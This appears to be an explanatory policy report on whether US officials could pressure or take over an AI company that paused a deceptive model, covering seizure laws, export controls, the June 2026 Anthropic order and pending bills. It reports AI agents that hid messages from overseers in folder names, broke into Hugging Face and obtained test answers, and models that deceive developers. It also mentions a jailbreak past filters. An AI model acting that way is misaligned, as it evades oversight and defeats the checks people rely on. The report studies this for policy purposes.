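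The government would need something to offer in exchange for a golden share in an AI company. U.S. Steel's buyer needed approval for a merger, and Intel was waiting for its grants. A frontier developer that wanted federal money, land or approval for a deal might accept similar terms, and should check them for any veto over shutting down its work. A developer that had already paused would have strong reason to refuse such terms.

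The government's legal authority to buy such stakes is also uncertain. According to Press, the Pentagon has never stated what law allows its investments, and the likely justifications don't hold up. Williams (2026) reports in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* that a Senate panel wanted to limit these investments, create an oversight board and require briefings. The legal doubts matter less when a company welcomes the money, but a company that didn't want the government as a shareholder would have a strong incentive to challenge its authority in court.

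### Nvidia's chief executive

Officials can also press a company informally. On November 12, 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia over an affair that had raised national security questions. The board insisted it wasn't considering his return, then reinstated him 11 days later.

The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage over the board. A defense official told Newsweek that the conversations "never happened" and that Hegseth, Feinberg and Michael had made no such proposal (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*).

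The Act doesn't let a president choose a company's executives. But The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* reports that an administration official told the Washington Post the government could use it to force Nvidia to move production to less profitable military work. Threatening to do so would have let officials use a lawful power to press for Huang's reinstatement, which they couldn't lawfully order. They could try the same with a paused company, for example by threatening to claim its computing capacity for defense work unless it resumed training.

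The Pentagon's denial leaves it unclear whether anyone seriously considered this. But Trump himself said he had been in touch with the board and "convinced them" to bring Huang back. The Jerusalem Post reports that Vice President Vance also spoke privately with Huang and helped assure the directors that the administration didn't consider him a security threat. The administration therefore helped reverse a major decision at one of the world's most important technology companies in less than two weeks, with no known legal order.

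Huang wanted his job back, and the directors only had to change their minds about one person. A board asked to restart a deceptive model would have to overrule its own safety team and accept the blame if something went wrong. But the episode suggests that if a chief executive had ordered the pause and the directors were divided, officials could encourage them to appoint someone willing to resume. Employees who agreed with the pause might stop this by protesting, as OpenBrain's employees do in *AI 2027*.

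### Which measures could restart the work

| Measure | What it threatens | Could it restart the work? | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canceling contracts | A small part of revenue, more if other customers leave | Only if the company gives in | The company can do without government business |
| An irrevocable license | Control of a model already supplied | No, but it can keep the old model in use | The government has no copy it can run |
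| Export controls | Sales and foreign employees' access | Only if the company gives in; controls on the paused model would slow the work | The company can survive the lost sales |
| A minority stake | Some independence | No, unless other shareholders agree | The government is outvoted |
| A golden share with a veto over shutdowns | Managers' freedom to stop | Possibly | The company never grants one, or its researchers won't cooperate |
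| Pressure on the board | The chief executive's job and good relations with Washington | Yes, if the directors yield | The directors believe the safety evidence |

A company willing to lose money can withstand most of these measures until its money runs out. One with large debts and a single main product might not survive several months of export controls. If it went bankrupt, a buyer who didn't share its concerns could acquire its computers and model files. An official who wanted the model finished might then succeed, but months later and probably without many of the people who knew how it worked.

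## Could the government take over a paused company and run it?

The government could probably seize a paused company's data centers, but it would struggle to restart the research inside them. Congress wrote the seizure laws still in force for factories and mines, and a court might not apply them to an AI model. Restarting a halted training run would also require employees, who could quit. No official appears to have publicly proposed seizing an AI company because it paused.

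Partial ownership is a more popular idea. In June 2026, Trump told reporters that a partnership with the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing," as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026). According to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, Senator Bernie Sanders argued around the same time that the government should own half of the large AI companies, and senior officials had reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profits. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in March that nationalization "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory," according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

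### Four kinds of takeover

In a seizure, officials take possession of a business and run it while its owners keep the title. In a purchase, the government pays to become the owner. A merged national project would put several companies' researchers and chips under common direction. In soft nationalization, the government gradually gains control through contracts, security clearances and shares in the company, until the company can no longer decide for itself whether to restart a training run.

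| Form | What the government gets | Law it could use now | What Congress would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright seizure | Temporary possession | Two plant-seizure laws | Clear power over software and models |
| Purchase | Ownership | Condemnation of land and buildings, or a voluntary sale | Power to acquire the rest of the company, and the money |
| Merged national project | Direction of several companies' staff and chips | Contracts and voluntary agreements | Funding, and power over companies that won't join |
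| Soft nationalization | Growing influence over decisions | Procurement rules, clearances and export controls | Possibly a firmer basis for buying shares |

Companies that merged their research would normally worry about antitrust law. The Defense Production Act protects certain voluntary industry agreements from it, and Congress has made that protection permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950, Before Passage of P.L. 113-172*. A merged project could therefore rely on that protection even if the Act's main powers lapse on December 11.

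### The plant-seizure laws

The main seizure power outside wartime is section 3816 of Title 50, which Congress passed in 1948. The U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* sets out how it works:

1. Congress authorizes the purchase of an article or material exclusively for the armed forces.
2. The president decides that national security requires prompt delivery and orders it from a company capable of producing it. If the order costs more than $25 million, he must first notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days.
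3. If the company refuses the order or fails to fill it, he may immediately take possession of any plant, mine or other facility of that company. A government agency then runs it to make the goods.
4. The government pays fair compensation, in the form of rent.

Executives who willfully refuse face up to three years in prison, compared with one year under the Defense Production Act. But officials must tell the company that an order is issued under this section, so refusing an ordinary rated order wouldn't expose the company to seizure.

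Finishing a frontier model would cost far more than $25 million, so the 60-day wait would apply. Recesses longer than three days don't count toward the 60 days, so the wait could last several months. The statute also lets either chamber block the order with a resolution, but the Supreme Court struck down vetoes of that kind in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so the delay may be the only safeguard left. To avoid it, officials could order something cheaper, such as the latest checkpoint.

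The company's best defense would be the statute's wording. Section 3816 covers "articles or materials" but, unlike the Defense Production Act, doesn't mention services. A company could argue that a training run is neither an article nor a material, and that Congress never authorized buying the model exclusively for the armed forces. The government might answer that a dedicated military version, like Claude Gov, meets both conditions. The company would be in a weaker position if it accepted the order and then couldn't make the model behave as required, because the section applies to companies that fail to fill an order as well as to those that refuse it.

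Many developers rent their computers, which causes a different problem for the government. The president may seize a facility of the company that received the order, but a rented data center belongs to a cloud company that hasn't refused an order.

A second law, section 4882 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Industrial mobilization*), applies only in time of war or when war is imminent. The president can then order products of a type that a company usually makes or could make, and seize its plant if it doesn't comply. Congress doesn't have to authorize the particular item first. A court would have to decide whether an undeclared conflict counted as war, and whether an AI developer has a manufacturing plant.

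The government also couldn't use the requisition power in Title II of the Defense Production Act, because that power lapsed in 1953. Congress deleted the expired provisions in 2009, according to the U.S. Code, so a president who wanted the power back would need a new law.

### What a purchase would cost

Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, and federal agencies need authority from Congress to use the power. They have that authority for land and buildings. Under a 1931 law, the government can become the owner as soon as it files a declaration in court and deposits its estimate of the price, so it could acquire a company's own data centers fairly quickly and argue about the price later. No general law gives the president the same power over a company's shares, code or model weights.

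Taking over the whole company would be extremely expensive. Schneier and Sanders (2026) recall in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the two companies filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026 amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations. One trillion dollars is about two-thirds of the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027. A pause would probably lower the price, since investors would pay less for a company whose best model was on hold.

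Some supporters of nationalization would rather not pay the owners. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) suggests giving them "$20 and bus fare," which the Fifth Amendment rules out. Schneier and Sanders would instead wait for the companies to fail in the markets and then turn them into public agencies. A company that ran out of money during a long pause would be an obvious candidate.

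Congress can create a takeover power quickly when it fears a crisis. In July 2008 it passed a law letting a new regulator take charge of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The regulator did so that September and replaced both chief executives. If a president could persuade Congress that an AI company's pause was an emergency, asking for a similar law would probably work better than relying on section 3816.

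### The railroads and Montgomery Ward

President Wilson took over most of the country's railroads in December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War. Freight bound for the eastern ports had backed up so badly that the railroads were running short of empty cars. A 1916 law let him seize transportation systems in wartime. His Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, ran the railroads as a single system, mostly through the companies' own managers. In March 1918, Congress guaranteed the owners rent based on their recent earnings. The government returned the railroads in March 1920, after losing more than $1 billion on them.

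Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department store company, resisted much harder. In April 1944 it defied an order from the War Labor Board to extend a union contract in Chicago, and its workers went on strike. President Roosevelt had the Commerce Department take over the Chicago operation. When the chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to leave, soldiers carried him out of his office. The government gave the business back about two weeks later. Ward continued to defy the board, and in December the Army seized its properties in seven cities. Army officers ran them without the cooperation of Ward's senior executives.

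Roosevelt relied on a 1943 law for seizing plants in labor disputes and on his powers as commander in chief. A judge ruled in January 1945 that the law didn't apply to Ward because it covered production and Ward only sold goods. An appeals court reversed him, reading "production" broadly enough to include distribution. The Army returned the properties that October, before the Supreme Court could settle the question. A modern court could read "articles or materials" just as broadly, although Roosevelt was acting during a world war.

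The same spring, the Army took over Ken-Rad, a Kentucky maker of radio tubes with about 5,000 employees, after the company resisted a wage order. In *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp. v. Badeau* (1944), a federal court refused to stop the seizure. Ken-Rad admitted that its plants made only essential war materials, but a company selling chatbots to the public couldn't be forced to admit the same about its products.

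In all these cases, the workers could keep doing a job they already knew. The main obstacles were poor coordination among the railroads and stubborn owners at Ward and Ken-Rad. Soldiers could remove Avery, and Ward's clerks could still fill orders. At a paused AI company, the people who stopped the work may also be the ones who know how to do it.

### What officials would need to restart the run

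Model weights are files, so they are easy to copy, but on their own they only let someone run the model. To continue training it, engineers also need the optimizer's state (running averages that help set how far each weight moves at the next step), the run's settings, and a record of the data the model has already seen. For reinforcement learning, they also need the practice tasks and the software that grades the model's attempts.

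Developers normally save most of what is needed to resume training so they can recover from a crash, and a cooperative company could hand it over in a day. An uncooperative one could resist handing over the encryption keys. A company that was sure its model was dangerous could also delete the checkpoint before any order arrived, though deleting it afterwards might be a crime. Early deletion would be drastic, but it would force the government to repeat the training, which could take months.

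Officials would need enough chips of the right kind. Code tuned for one type of chip may run badly, or not at all, on another, so the simplest course would be to keep using the company's data centers. If a cloud company owned them, officials would need its cooperation.

Know-how is much harder to seize. According to jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, there is no formula for success in one. Experiments succeed for reasons nobody can explain, and it can take intricate investigation to understand why a training run was disappointing. Much of the most valuable knowledge is in people's heads. Meta hired top researchers from its competitors for tens of millions of dollars each and still hadn't rejoined the leaders when jhallard wrote in 2026.

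In the takeover he imagines, the government first forces a lab to retrain a model without its safeguards. The lab delivers, but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four essential people leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers. Investors lose confidence, the lab can't pay for the computers it has promised to buy, and the government rescues it in return for board seats. Officials then control a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

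The story is an informed guess from someone whose former colleagues would benefit if officials believed it. The railroads kept running under William McAdoo after the federal government took control of them in 1917, and plenty of engineers would stay for the salary or because they disagreed with the pause. But restarting an AI training run requires more judgment than running a railroad, so even a few resignations could seriously hamper it.

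### If the people who found the danger resign

The government can't force researchers to stay. It could make leaving harder for some, since many work on visas that depend on their employer or on official goodwill. But officials would probably want the staff to have security clearances, which foreign nationals generally can't get.

Federal pay would make it even harder to keep staff. Schneier and Sanders want to bring salaries into line with the civil service, where most career salaries top out at around $200,000, and let dissatisfied employees leave. Money might not keep the core researchers anyway, since according to jhallard a surprising share of them are already worth tens of millions of dollars. Still, a government that mainly wanted to finish the model would do better to keep the company's existing pay.

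The resignations would also change who was left to judge the model, because the people most worried about it would tend to leave first. The researchers who discovered the deception would know which tests the model had learned to pass and which results had made them suspicious. Their successors might run the standard tests, get clean results and tell officials in good faith that the problem was solved. Officials could reduce this risk by hiring the departed researchers as outside reviewers, if they were willing to let critics see the evidence.

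AI systems that do research could make the staff easier to replace. jhallard argues that a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers would stop functioning under government pressure, whereas one that depends on 15 executives overseeing automated research would be more like an ordinary defense contractor, which officials know how to manage. He thinks the government's best option might be to wait for this shift. Amodei's account of AI increasingly helping to build the next generation suggests that the shift was under way by late 2026, but nobody knows whether the last few dozen researchers will be replaceable.

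A safety pause complicates this argument because the AI model best able to do the company's research may be the one it has stopped using. If officials had that model finish its own training, they would be relying on the system they had most reason to distrust, much as OpenBrain does in the race ending of *AI 2027*. They could instead use an older model or a competitor's, which might be able to keep the software running but less able to recognize what had alarmed the people who left.

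### The Pentagon's own computers

The Pentagon wants to own more AI equipment. In April 2026 it asked Congress for $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure," according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* describes the request as a multi-year investment in a "sovereign AI arsenal."

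Most of the money would go to government-owned computing, and some to facilities that contractors own and operate. It would expand regional computing centers at home and abroad and pay for small, containerized systems for the field. The regional centers would support a "strategic training core," so the Pentagon evidently plans to train models as well as run them. The overview's one-paragraph description of the program doesn't include a size or completion date for the training core.

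DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports a $29.5 billion plan, which probably overlaps with the $46 billion. The plan would replace scattered clusters of chips with new supercomputers in secure data centers built for classified work. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports $4.2 billion for the program in the procurement budget, with no funding in fiscal 2025 or 2026.

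All $46 billion depends on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget law that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. By June, Senate appropriators doubted there would be another for defense, as Novelly reported in *‘A terrible risk’* (2026). The stopgap law now funding the government keeps agencies at fiscal 2026 levels, and this program's level that year was zero.

Even the full request would be modest by the industry's standards. jhallard writes that some frontier labs have already promised to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimated that the largest training runs possible by 2030 would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. The Pentagon would also have to build the data centers first, so if a company paused this winter, officials who wanted to finish its model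 would have to use the company's own machines or rent others.

### A national project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave the idea of a government project its most official support. In November 2024 it urged Congress to fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. The Commission proposed long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they needed. Although it compared the program to the Manhattan Project, it recommended paying private companies, not seizing them. A paused company could decline the money, though its competitors would receive more.

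Security is probably the best argument for going further. *Safety Features* cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models. Belfield proposes a joint project between companies, the United States and its allies, which he thinks could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single country. It would start as a pilot and gradually grow until it absorbed the remaining projects. Companies would join because they needed the advanced chips that the partners controlled, so a company that had paused on its own might be unable to resume without joining.

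Those who expect soft nationalization think a single government project is unlikely, because the industry is too large and too entangled with the rest of the economy, and because officials can get most of what they want through contracts, clearances and board seats. Recent events mostly support this view. The administration has threatened Anthropic, restricted its models and bought shares in other kinds of companies, but it hasn't taken over a lab. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised working with AI companies over regulating them at the signing of the White House accord.

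The R Street Institute rejects both kinds. In its view, competing companies discover what works by trying different things, whereas a government that owned them would have to choose the winners itself, and companies would then put their effort into pleasing officials. It also fears that a government with a stake in AI companies would use that stake to control what their models tell people. It quotes David Sacks's warning that nationalization would speed up the "corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward." *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

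Competition matters to a paused company because other developers can substitute for it. Merging the developers would remove those substitutes, so every pause would become a national pause, and officials would have a much stronger reason to refuse it.

### Would the government keep the pause?

A takeover would at least give the officials deciding whether to restart the model direct access to the evidence. They wouldn't have to worry about quarterly revenue, and they would have trouble blaming the company if the restarted model caused a disaster.

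*Safety Features* describes how a government project could remain able to stop. The project would set risk thresholds in advance and halt when it reached them. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would need a positive case for safety before each new stage. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could block it from training a new model. Employees who disagreed could object anonymously through a representative. The project's leaders would keep the option of giving up on building AGI quickly.

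None of these arrangements exists, and a government that seized a company to finish its model would have little interest in creating them. Hegseth has written that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Classification would make it harder for employees to warn the public, and the most worried employees might already have left. So the new managers would probably restart the training run as soon as they had people who could operate it.

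A takeover with a different purpose could extend the pause. Schneier and Sanders want public AI labs to build useful tools instead of AGI, and to limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public. An agency with that mission would have little reason to rush a deceptive model. The same could be true if officials stepped in because the model frightened them, which is part of the White House's motive in *AI 2027*. For either kind of takeover, Congress would do best to write the board's veto into the law that creates the project, because officials would be unlikely to grant one later, when they had a half-finished model and China was a few months behind.

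## When has the US government itself halted or restricted an AI model?

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models for 19 days and asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. These cases are the best evidence that officials worried about security will give up using a frontier model, at least for a while. They are weaker evidence that officials would accept a pause in research, because both companies had finished their models and the government restricted only who could use them.

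### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that blocked many requests related to hacking, including a lot of harmless ones. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organizations to use in defending computer systems.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon soon found a way past some of Fable 5's filters. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of these findings, Anthropic received an order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, to keep all foreign nationals, anywhere in the world, from using either model. Because Anthropic couldn't filter users by nationality, it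 switched both models off for everyone and left its older ones running.

The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes a wider fear in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models.

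Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The company warned that recalling models over such a narrow flaw would stop nearly every new release in the industry. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but the government doesn't seem to have published any evidence against it.

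Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, later claimed that Anthropic had refused to withdraw a jailbroken model. Anthropic didn't mention such a request in its statement on the day of the order and described only spoken evidence of one possible jailbreak. Either way, officials were willing to take a product away from hundreds of millions of people three days after its launch, based on evidence its developer considered minor.

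### A letter to one company

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a license for particular exports. The department doesn't have to write a rule for the whole industry first. The letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
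- The department's own regulations let it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds were open to challenge. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce, covered models' weights but not the models themselves. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet, without receiving its code, isn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department didn't already have that power. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, while the letter covered every foreigner.

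An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the department withdrew it before any court is known to have ruled. The order still ended the release quickly because Anthropic obeyed it immediately. But switching off a service is much easier than restarting research, so the June case doesn't show that a government letter could end a pause as quickly.

### How the government lifted the order

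On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. Anthropic restored access for some US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government wanted those organizations to have it.

Fable 5 took longer. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

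Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, citing an evaluation of the models' current "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick also said the previous two weeks had been spent working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, though the dispute had been about a jailbreak, not misalignment.

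At the same time, Anthropic promised the government that it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a voluntary standard for the industry. Officials who had tested a model themselves would be much better able to judge a later decision to pause it.

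Anthropic objected to how the government acted. It wants officials to have the power to block unsafe deployments, but through a process that Congress sets out in law and that is based on technical facts.

### GPT-5.6 and early government access

On June 2, ten days before the order to Anthropic, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on cooperation between AI companies and the government. According to MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control*, it directed a group led by the National Security Agency to create a voluntary process for companies to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release.

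On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that it had previewed GPT-5.6 to the government and, at the government's request, would first release it to a small group of partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the partners as vetted. OpenAI had told the government who they were, and called the limit a "short-term step" toward a wider release within weeks.

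The limited release lasted two weeks, according to MINT Research's summary of an analysis by the technology policy writer Michelle De Mooy. About 100 organizations were on the approved list, and the criteria for choosing them were unpublished. De Mooy argues that this secrecy gives the executive branch broad discretion over which models reach the public.

OpenAI agreed to the request, so the case can't show what officials would have done if it had refused. But two weeks earlier, the government had made OpenAI's nearest competitor withdraw two models, so OpenAI must have known it could receive a similar letter.

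### Did any restriction reach training or internal use?

The June 12 letter also applied to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, who couldn't use either model without a license. Two weeks later, the second letter exempted them for Mythos 5. The order didn't cover American employees or prevent Anthropic from training new models.

Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, the department's reasoning could require licenses for foreign employees who build or maintain AI systems inside the United States. Since frontier labs employ many foreign researchers, the government could slow a training run this way without ordering anyone to stop it, though it isn't known to have tried.

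The limits on GPT-5.6 applied to customers. Early access under the June 2 order covers unreleased models, but only so that officials can examine them before release. A company could use a dangerous model internally for months without reaching the 30-day window.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July break-in involved models that OpenAI hadn't released. The company was testing their hacking ability in what it believed was an isolated environment, with reduced safeguards. According to MINT Research's summary of an account that two OpenAI researchers later gave at a security conference, agents faced with impossible tasks used a shared software repository to exchange messages, passwords and ways of breaking in.

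After an incident on July 4, OpenAI removed the agents' message board and repaired the flaws it knew about. When testing resumed, the agents hid messages in folder names instead. They then used techniques they had learned on OpenAI's systems to break into Hugging Face, taking more than 17,000 actions against it, and obtained the answers to the test.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, object to describing these models as having gone rogue. They argue that the agents were following OpenAI's instructions to find complex routes through a computer system, and they blame the people who had reduced the safeguards and isolated the test badly. Their criticism of OpenAI is fair, but nobody had asked the agents to rebuild a channel that the company had just removed, and OpenAI found signs that its training had rewarded similar behavior.

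Officials' reaction to a pause could depend on what they think the problem is. A company can fix poor containment by changing its test environment, then carry on. But if the models have learned to get around the people supervising them, better containment may not be enough, and stopping the training looks more reasonable.

### Washington's private response

The administration isn't known to have ordered OpenAI to stop anything after the break-in. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House worked with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked its "ad-hoc" strategy. Because the measures were secret, the public can't tell whether they cover when a company must stop or who decides when it can restart.

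The government responded to an actual break-in at another company with private talks, whereas in June it had issued an order within days of a jailbreak with no reported victims. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI had already stopped much of the work itself. Export controls would also have achieved little against models that had no customers. Still, this administration seems to find it easier to stop foreigners from using a model than to stop an American company from developing one.

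### Bills that would let the government stop a model

Members of Congress responded with bills that would go further. None had become law by early December, and they will lapse unless lawmakers pass them before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

| Bill | Status | Who could stop a model | Would it protect a company that stops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House July 23; in committee in September | The commerce secretary | Only while a federal suspension is in force |
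| AI Kill Switch Act | Announced July 23 | The Department of Homeland Security | Not directly |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Unveiled September 23; unlikely to pass | A new federal department | Probably, by making it illegal to resume |

The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, led by California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

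The act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk." The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain weapons or crimes, or the model evading its developer's or user's control.

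The bill text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), sets out how a suspension would work:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The company can ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary must decide within 30. The secretary has to show that the evidence supports the order.
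3. A final order lasts up to 90 days. The secretary can renew it, but only after making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Such an order could help a company that had paused over a deceptive model. The company would have to report the deception if it occurred outside a designed test and materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside assessors, who must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours. If the secretary then suspended the model, anyone who willfully restarted it could face 10 years in prison. The order would also bind anyone who bought the company, so officials couldn't wait for it to go bankrupt and a less cautious owner to resume the work.

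But the protection would depend on the commerce secretary, whom the president can fire and whose department also handles orders under the Defense Production Act. The bill makes its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but it sets no similar limit on officials who want work to resume. If the secretary declined to suspend the model or let the order lapse, the company would be as exposed to pressure as it is now.

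The AI Kill Switch Act comes from California Democrat Ted Lieu and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order large AI companies to shut down, suspend or slow models that pose an unacceptable risk to public safety or national security, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). Companies would have to maintain the technical ability to comply. This requirement would make a pause easier to carry out, but the bill's reported terms don't protect a company that stops by choice.

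### The superintelligence bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would go much further. Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. It defines superintelligence to include systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks and systems that could disempower humanity. Violators of the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

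Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban models with certain "precursor characteristics," including the ability to deceive humans. A company that discovered its model was deceptive would then break the law if it resumed without fixing the problem. Officials who wanted the model finished would have to argue that a general power in the Defense Production Act overrode a newer, more specific ban, which would be a hard case to win. Competitors would have to stop too, so the company wouldn't fall behind them.

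A ban could also discourage companies from looking for deception, since finding it might expose them to penalties. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by protecting companies that report a problem promptly and stop work.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, presents the bill partly as a way to hold companies to their own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development" in some circumstances, OpenAI had said it would "halt further development," and Anthropic had said it would pause scaling or delay new models if its safeguards fell behind.

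*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Some employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. But the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to act on superintelligence, preferred a more measured approach. To become law, the bill would also need either the signature of Trump, who rejects a general slowdown, or enough votes to override his veto.

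### When officials might support a pause

Officials would be more likely to support a pause if they saw the evidence themselves. In June the government acted on a report it had received, then lifted the order after its own testers examined the safeguards. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes innovation, argued in 2026 that policymakers are poorly equipped to measure how fast AI is advancing. It wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let the agency advise senior officials directly.

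Direct access could also work against the company. Officials and Anthropic looked at the same jailbreak in June and disagreed about how serious it was. If officials examined a deceptive model and decided its developer was overreacting, they would feel more confident about demanding that work resume.

The danger would probably also have to threaten national security. The June order rested on the risk of a model reaching foreign military intelligence, and cyberattacks were the main concern. A model that lies to its developers doesn't obviously pose that kind of risk, so a company would do better to explain what the model could do if it escaped the developers' control, such as breaking into federal networks. But the government may want to use a model that can do that. Officials had good reason to fear Mythos 5, yet they let critical infrastructure operators have it back before the public got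 Fable 5.

A short pause is much easier to support. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 for about two weeks. These restrictions could be short because the companies had something specific to fix or a wider release already planned. But if a model were deceptive, the company might need many months to understand what had gone wrong, and nobody knows how to train a filter that reliably removes deception. The company could still set dates for reviewing the pause and publish the test results it would need to resume. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require the government to state in every suspension order the conditions for lifting it.

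IFP proposes a way to reduce the economic harm of a longer slowdown. The government would identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research into serving customers, building applications or making AI safer. Officials who fear losing AI's economic benefits would have less reason to object, because existing models would keep running and might become more widely available. IFP doesn't claim the thresholds are ready, and it recommends preparing for such a policy before anyone decides to use it.

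IFP also wants to avoid policies that systematically put cautious companies at a disadvantage. The surest way to do that is to make competitors pause too, but the administration has little record of doing so. It restricted Anthropic alone on June 12 and did not ask OpenAI for a limited release until GPT-5.6 was ready. A company that pauses has an interest in its competitors pausing too, but officials worried about China have a reason to keep those competitors working, since one company's pause would reduce the country's lead much less than a pause by all of them.

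Supporters and opponents of a mandatory American pause would be closer to agreement if the United States could check what its rivals were doing. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the industry, oppose such a pause without an international agreement. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement with Beijing on basic inspections and safety standards. Sanders compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union.

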